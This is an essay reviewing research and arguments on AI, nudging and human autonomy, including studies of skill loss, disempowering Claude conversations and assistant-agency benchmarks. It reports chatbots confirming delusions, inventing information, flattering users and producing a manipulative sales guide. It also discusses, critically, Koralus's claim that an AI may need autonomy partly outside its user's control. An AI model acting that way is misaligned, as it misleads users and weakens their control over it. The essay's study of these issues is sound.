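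An auditor could put thousands of invented customers through an engine and publish how it treated each kind. This would catch crude discrimination, but probably not a nudge that depends on one person's history.

Koralus also asks who would pay for an assistant that shows them gruesome warnings they dislike. He concludes that many personalized nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user controls the AI. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because people buy software that blocks websites they can't resist, although they choose which sites to block and can usually cancel.

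He also worries about learning. For much of the twentieth century, many workers had final-salary pensions and little need to plan for retirement. When employers and governments changed the system, he argues, people who had never planned were probably less ready for the change. Automatic enrolment may repeat the problem if conditions change again. An AI with a fixed model of the world could cause the same problem in every area where people rely on it, because they would rarely examine the options it had ruled out.

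### Liquor cabinets and delegated choices

A reader of McCord's essay asked when paternalism is justified, and gave the example of a family that locks the liquor cabinet to protect an alcoholic relative. Most people would approve, and McCord could too, because he counts freedom from compulsion as part of autonomy and an alcoholic lacks it. The lock also restricts nothing except access to that cabinet. The reader's second example, an AI that talks someone out of violence, is even easier to justify because it protects other people and so isn't paternalism.

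The example of an alcoholic who gives his wife the key to the liquor cabinet is a harder case for McCord than it first appears. His essay opens with a person who eats sensibly all day but stops at ten in the evening, and with a system that rearranges her options at that hour. If she set up the system herself, for the same reason the alcoholic might give up his key, it enforces her own standard, and it is hard to see what she has lost. McCord's objection applies only if the system decided on its own that her evening eating was a failure of self-control rather than a pleasure.

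Another reader suggested that people could choose which parts of life to govern themselves and delegate the rest. Sunstein defended this freedom in his 2015 book *Choosing Not to Choose*, arguing that it is paternalistic to force people to make choices they would rather leave to others. His argument is a good reply to anyone who would require assistants to withhold recommendations from people who ask for them. It is a weaker reply to the concern about constitutional drift, because a person who chooses to delegate her insurance decisions may end up delegating everything without ever choosing to.

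Sunstein does not seem to have answered McCord directly. The closest he comes is in *Algorithmic Harm*, where Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) reply to other critics and discuss the benefits of personalization and the costs of forbidding it. They accept that algorithms are especially likely to harm unsophisticated consumers. This is close to McCord's point about inequality, but they worry about bad purchases, while he worries about lost judgment.

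### Systems built to hold attention

A Choice Engine steers people toward what someone thinks is good for them, but a video feed that optimizes for engagement shows them whatever keeps them watching, and its owner need not have a view on whether watching is good for them. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes how recommender systems predict what people will like and offer a handful of options chosen to bring them back. People usually have to ask a chatbot for a recommendation, whereas a feed gives them one before they have thought about what they want.

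The essay also gives the calculation behind the claim that AI mediates a fifth of people's waking lives. It starts from five hours a day of social media, video and music and assumes that recommendation systems steer about two-thirds of that time. The estimate excludes time spent with chatbots.

Koralus calls this kind of influence digital rhetoric. He uses "rhetoric" to mean changing people's views for a practical purpose, whether or not the change brings them closer to the truth. Plato compared rhetoric to cookery, which pleases people whether or not it nourishes them. Recommender systems automate this kind of persuasion by appealing to momentary desires, and any change in what people believe or value is a by-product.

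Koralus gives the example of a man in a hurry who opens a food delivery app. Without prompting, he would order fish and vegetables, and he would choose the same if he stopped to think. But a large banner shows him what is most popular nearby, and he orders that instead because he worries about missing out. The app hasn't removed any options or told him anything false. Koralus still thinks the choice is less his own, because the man wouldn't accept the fear of missing out as a reason on reflection.

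The designer in this example sincerely believes that the banner helps customers, which shows how easily the two faults can occur together. Koralus and McCord object that both kinds of system bypass judgment because they change what people do without giving them reasons to examine. This is usually true of a banner or a feed, but a Choice Engine can also explain its ranking. If it shows the woman the fuel costs and she changes her mind, she has used her judgment. The objection is therefore much weaker against an engine that gives reasons, though it is fair against one that works by arranging the options.

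The remedies also differ, because a paternalistic adviser becomes less of a threat if users can see and change its standard, but a company that earns money from every extra minute of use would still have a reason to hold people longer than they would like. Sunstein shares this concern. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car and got ten techniques, including showing buyers a slightly more expensive and less attractive model to make the intended car look like a bargain.

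### Evidence about skill

McCord cites three studies as early evidence that constitutional drift is already happening. The most relevant, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), is a school experiment. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the design, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had no AI.

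McCord reports that students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on an exam without it. This is accurate for the group that used GPT Base, but he omits the group that used GPT Tutor. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a Stanford summary of the study, says that GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and largely prevented the later harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this does not mean the tutor made students better at working alone. The omitted result is still useful to the institute because it suggests that design can prevent much of the harm.

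In the second study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI. McCord writes that they believed they were 24% faster, but 24% was their forecast before they started. Afterwards they estimated a 20% gain, which was still badly wrong, but by about 39 percentage points, not the 43 he gives.

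The experiment did not test whether anyone had lost skill, and its result on speed is now dated. In February 2026 METR, the research organization that ran it, described a follow-up whose estimates suggested that AI sped developers up. METR did not trust those estimates, partly because many developers held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI.

In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They scored about three points better than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. McCord concludes that people who know more about AI misjudge what it does to their independent capacity, but the participants were asked only about the work they had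 done with AI.

Other experiments have found that AI can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. However, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analysed logs from the mathematics platform ALEKS, found that generative AI reduced both how long students studied and how much they learned.

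Together, these results support a narrower claim than McCord's. People who let AI do an exercise for them tend to learn less from it, and people who use AI to understand the material may learn more. Losing a skill also isn't always a loss of autonomy. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, think a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to code alone if she achieves more with AI. They worry much more about people losing control over their own values or the ability to make decisions.

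### Disempowerment in real conversations

The best evidence about such decisions comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to hand over value judgments or act against their own values. They called this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

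Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message, which is much closer to McCord's fear than a mathematics exam is. A few later regretted sending the messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

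Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was well below average when a conversation showed that users had acted against their values. A company that trained its model only on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that users later regret. In a separate test, scores from a model that Anthropic uses to rate answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged responses with this potential.

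Among conversations that users had rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether individual users had changed, because the study looked at each conversation separately and did not follow anyone over time. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss private matters.

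Constitutional drift is a claim about what happens to the same person over years. An experiment that lasts an afternoon or a week can show that one step is possible, such as people learning less when AI does the work, but not that such losses accumulate, because people might notice them and change their habits. Buijsman and colleagues cite one study closer to the right timescale, in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and auditing is only one skill.

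A proper test would follow people for several years and occasionally ask them to make important decisions without AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports on a trial in British classrooms, calls for longer studies even for school mathematics. Researchers studying decisions about how to live would also need a comparison group that mostly does without AI, and METR has already had trouble getting programmers to work without it on single tasks.

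## What AI that supports people's own judgment would look like

Designers will not wait years for that evidence, and the school experiment in Turkey suggests that their choices matter. The chatbot that gave hints did far less harm than the one that gave answers. The Cosmos Institute places such differences on a scale, in which technology can augment, configure, simulate or replace a person's judgment. Autonomy is usually safer toward the augmenting end.

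A map augments judgment, because it shows a driver more than she can see and leaves her to decide where to go. A video service that plays the next episode by default configures judgment, because it makes one choice easier than the others. A language model that drafts a contract simulates judgment, because it produces clauses the user might have thought of herself, which she then accepts, changes or rejects. An agent that both drafts and sends the contract replaces her judgment, at least for that contract.

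The categories overlap, and with language models a lot depends on the user. A landlord who settles the terms of a lease and asks a model to phrase them is still doing the important thinking. If she asks for a standard lease and signs it unread, the model has in effect replaced her judgment. Designers can influence how she uses the model, though they can't control it. For instance, they can show the "Send" button only after she has scrolled through the draft.

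The institute also worries about simulation, for much the same reason that Law worries about drafts. The landlord may learn which of three leases works best without finding out whether she would have thought of the pet clause herself.

### Delegation and the autopilot

An obvious objection is that specialized societies depend on delegation. The institute partly agrees, and quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilization advances as people become able to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them. Using a machine to grind coffee, for example, doesn't make anyone less free.

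The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, takes the objection further. He considers a compromise in which people outsource any task they like, provided they keep their general-purpose abilities in practice some other way, but he doubts that those abilities would do much for anyone cut off from other people's knowledge. Franklin's Arctic expedition starved in a region that the local Netsilik people considered rich in food. Levy concludes that people should build backups into the networks they rely on rather than try to rely on them less. This counts against McCord's admiration for Thomas Jefferson's self-reliant farmer, since Levy points out that even subsistence farmers use knowledge from many people who died long ago.

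But even if the Netsilik had taught Franklin's men what to eat, the men would still have had to decide for themselves whether looking for the Northwest Passage was worth their lives. Levy allows that people might need certain abilities to be autonomous even if those abilities no longer help them flourish. His argument works well against a general suspicion of outsourcing skills, but much less well against the narrower claim that people should keep deliberating about their aims.

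The autopilot is a harder case because it takes over decisions as well as labour. Early flight instruments extended the pilot's senses, later ones proposed corrections, and the autopilot makes the corrections itself. The institute says that judgment has moved into design and oversight. People write the rules, set the limits and deal with unusual cases, and flying is safer as a result. The institute still doubts that oversight is enough, because people who only supervise may lose the habits that good supervision requires.

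Aviation has ways of dealing with this. Everyone agrees where the plane should land, mistakes show up quickly, and the authorities make pilots keep training. A woman who supervises an AI that replies to her friends and plans her weekends has no goal that everyone agrees on, may not notice a mistake for years, and doesn't have to keep practising.

### How a question can change someone's mind

Koralus's paper on AI agents is the most careful attempt by anyone close to the institute to describe a better kind of help. Koralus argues that people now face more choices than they can think through. If they refuse help from AI, they may feel overwhelmed and fall behind those who accept it, but if they accept, they may end up living by someone else's priorities. In his keynote at the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI* (2026), he added that people become more productive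 as they let AI into higher levels of their thinking, since giving it a broad goal often works better than managing each step. This makes it most tempting to rely on AI for the most important decisions.

Koralus's way out begins with the fact that outside influences change people's views all the time without controlling them as people. A woman who looks out of the window and sees rain now believes that it is raining, and the belief is her own. Koralus thinks a good question can work in a similar way. Suppose she defines knowledge as justified true belief. Someone asks her about a man who checks his watch at noon and finds that it shows noon, not knowing that it has stopped. His belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know the time. If she agrees, she has to give up her definition. She would be rejecting it on her own judgment of the case, whether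 the question came from her, from Socrates or from a machine.

Koralus calls the goal of such questioning erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for asking. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever of the relevant questions she considered, even if she hasn't considered any of them. For example, someone who stocks her fridge with care can eat whatever is at the front, and she would probably still choose it after thinking about nutrition for an hour. She would be less likely to do so if the fridge held only cake and champagne.

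He also says people need to seek equilibrium only "weakly", by responding to questions when they arise without hunting for them. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't have to ask whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects the institute wants people to examine every choice.

The theory also explains what went wrong in Koralus's example of a hurried man who chose his dinner because of a "most popular" banner. His usual choice of fish and vegetables was already in equilibrium. The banner gave him more information, but it led him to a choice he would have abandoned after a few questions about his health or the delivery time.

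A tourist might see the same banner and decide, on reflection, that popularity is the best evidence she has, in which case the banner helps her. A designer therefore can't tell whether the banner supports autonomy without knowing what each customer would think on reflection, which is close to the problem McCord found in Choice Engines. Koralus can reply that his system would ask each user instead of guessing. But he also wants it to spare people effort, and whenever it skips a question to do that, it has to guess the answer.

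### The tutor and the questions

Koralus proposes deciding which questions are relevant by using an inquiry complex, a structured set of questions that a community of truth-seekers thinks a serious view must withstand. For example, philosophers who disagree about almost everything can often agree on whether an essay is good, because they agree on which problems it should have addressed. The set changes as the community's members learn.

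His model for the AI is a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure her students know the main positions and have faced the main questions. She has her own view, which affects what she asks, but students who haven't read her work may never find out what it is. They can reach a different view and still do well. She tries to keep them from holding a view they would drop if they considered a question they have been avoiding.

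A system like this would know a great deal about its user, so Koralus adds six requirements:

| Requirement | What it involves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Protection fit for freedom of thought, a higher standard than freedom of expression needs | People do not censor their own deliberation |
| Security | Resistance to planted instructions and impersonation | Users do not have to second-guess the system |
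| User control | Users own the important settings, and nobody else can change them or cut off the service | Companies and governments cannot use the system as leverage |
| Mutual learning | Systems learn from users and from each other, with users' permission | The questions keep up with a changing world |
| A market | Agents compete, and so do inquiry complexes | Better ones spread |
| Modularity | Users can add new components, perhaps storing their questions apart from the model that processes them | Users get new technology without giving up control |

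Koralus sees no reason in principle why engineers couldn't meet all of these requirements, though he does not say how they would. Some also conflict with things he says elsewhere. He objects to personalized nudges because people who see different things have no shared experience to argue about, but his own system would also be highly personalized. Shared inquiry complexes reduce this problem within a community, but not between communities.

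If users choose their communities, no central authority picks the questions. But a young man who spends his time with gamblers may get the gamblers' questions, which are mostly about how to bet and seldom about whether to bet. Koralus could say that gamblers are not truth-seekers, but then someone has to judge who is. He concedes that no inquiry can finally settle which questions are appropriate. That is a reasonable philosophical position, but a product has to start with some list of questions, and many users will never change it.

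An AI that asks questions can still steer people. If a woman is wondering whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one in another city, an assistant could ask how she would feel if she were still at the same desk at sixty, or how her children would feel about losing their friends. Both are fair questions, but an assistant that asked only one of them would be pushing her. Koralus accepts this, and said in his keynote that only the aim, and no fixed sequence of questions, distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. He concludes that the AI must itself seek the truth, and that it may need significant autonomy to protect human autonomy.

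This is the least comfortable part of his proposal. A user can read every question the assistant asked and still not know what it was aiming at. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with user control, because an assistant that does whatever its owner wants will flatter her if she wants flattery, and it can resist her only if it is partly outside her control. A market in assistants would help a little, since she could put the same problem to several and see which questions each one left out.

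### Prototypes without results

Koralus's HAI Lab has built a first version called Inquiry Chat, which it describes in *The Inquiry Complex*. The open-source program stores part of an inquiry complex as a graph of questions, with background material for each. An AI takes the user through the questions in a Socratic style, by text or voice, and tracks her progress towards equilibrium. The release includes two sets of questions drawn from Mill's *On Liberty*, and tools that let AI coding agents make new sets from other books, so the questions currently depend on which book someone chooses. The lab is also working on a system to supplement Oxford tutorials, partly to find out whether language models can ask the right questions. It has published no results from either project.

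Most of the projects the institute funds have no reported results yet. One of them, Priori, turns the hidden choices in an AI answer into adjustable controls, which makes it easier for users to see how a system configures them. It could also give them more to decide than they can cope with, which is the other side of Koralus's dilemma. Its builder, Steven Molotnikov, is studying its effects with Cathy Fang, who led an earlier randomized trial of how chatbots affect their users, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. They have not reported any findings yet. *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* (2026) lists many related projects, including PAUSE, a chatbot that resists giving final verdicts on difficult questions, and a medical assistant that asks about a patient's values before it recommends a treatment. It describes each project in one line and gives no results.

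Several of these projects deal with second-order preferences, which are wants about one's own wants. A man may click on celebrity gossip every night and wish that he didn't. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems cannot learn this from his behaviour, which shows only the clicks, so they would have to ask him. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes having a language model talk with users until they can put their values into words. This fits Koralus's view that people partly form their judgments by answering questions.

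The harder problem is checking whether an AI has changed someone's preferences in a way she would accept. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a formal test called reflective endorsement:

*J*(τ) = *D*(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the whole course of events, including how the person's preferences changed, and θ_T is her preferences at a later time T. *D* measures how far she supports what happened when she looks back from T. The choice of T matters because the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written might have passed this test after a minute and failed it after a week.

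The test has a serious weakness when used alone. A feed that slowly turns a calm reader into someone who loves outrage may pass, because she is now glad of the change. This is another example of constitutional drift, and *Constructive Alignment* does not rely on endorsement alone. The Cosmos Institute's *What will you build for?* reports that participants at the institute's first symposium left open how to build for second-order preferences without becoming paternalistic.

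### Two published tests

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which the institute and FIRE helped fund, compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls and randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models. About three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to it about travel.

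About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move as it had in the polls, both on US politics (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such pattern in the conversations about travel. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, barely changed after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this.

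The result is mildly reassuring about these models' political influence. It is weaker evidence about autonomy because, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a good discussion without giving them the same reasons. The conversations also averaged ten minutes and dealt with public policy rather than participants' own lives.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how assistants behave, not how their users are affected. They had GPT-4.1 write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and sent the messages to 25 models. Another model, o3, scored each answer, starting at ten points and deducting points for specified faults.

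| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
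| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

"Defer" here means leaving the decision to the user, which is the opposite of the deference that worries McCord. This test is the closest to his concerns. Models typically hesitated and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 59.5%, and xAI's lowest, at 17.8%. Yet Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%, so an assistant can refuse to choose for people and still push them towards conventional goals.

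These scores depend heavily on what Sturgeon and colleagues count as support. Their human raters often disagreed with each other, and o3 matched the average rating more closely than individual raters did. The researchers warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and each test is a single message, whereas tutoring takes a whole conversation.

The test of unusual values also raises a problem for Koralus. An assistant scores high if it accepts the user's love of palindromes and acts on it. A good tutor might first ask whether palindromes are worth a lower salary, and the grader could count that as pushing. A high-scoring assistant would probably help Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, while Koralus's assistant would probably ask him a few questions.

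### Building instead of regulating

McCord would rather build and fund better tools than have governments require them. When a Cosmos Institute reader asked about a left-right coalition for sensible regulation, he replied that regulation was not the best tool for most of these concerns. He called the EU's AI Act an example of "doctor-induced illness", saying it had created compliance costs that only the largest companies could afford and did essentially nothing about the risks. He would like a coalition to ask what to build, fund and teach, and which institutions to form.

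The point about cost is good, because a grantee with $10,000 and 90 days can't hire a compliance department. But McCord gives no evidence that the Act has achieved nothing. One of its articles also restricts harmful manipulation by AI, which is very close to his concern. Hewitt and colleagues cite that article as one reason to measure how chatbots influence people.

The main objection to his approach is that markets reward convenience. One founder, commenting on the notes from the institute's symposium, wrote that "almost no one with money gives a hoot about any of this". That is one person's experience, but the institute also lists the conflict between autonomy and capital markets as an open question. AI products show signs of this conflict too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% at declining to act as a user's partner or adviser, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12%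 and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse, though they can't show that these incentives caused the drop.

McCord's favourite counterexample is the Bloomberg terminal, which he says is designed to improve traders' decisions rather than to be convenient. Traders pay for that because a bad decision soon costs them money. Someone whose judgment about her own life slowly worsens sees no such immediate loss, so she has little reason to pay for an assistant that makes her think. Donations can fund prototypes of one, but they are unlikely to pay for a service that competes with free assistants used by hundreds of millions of people.

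Regulation could help with some of Koralus's requirements. A dominant company has little reason to let users take their data and questions to a competitor, or to make their deliberations private even from the company. A legislature could require both without deciding what a good life is, and could exempt small developers to avoid most of the burdens McCord fears.
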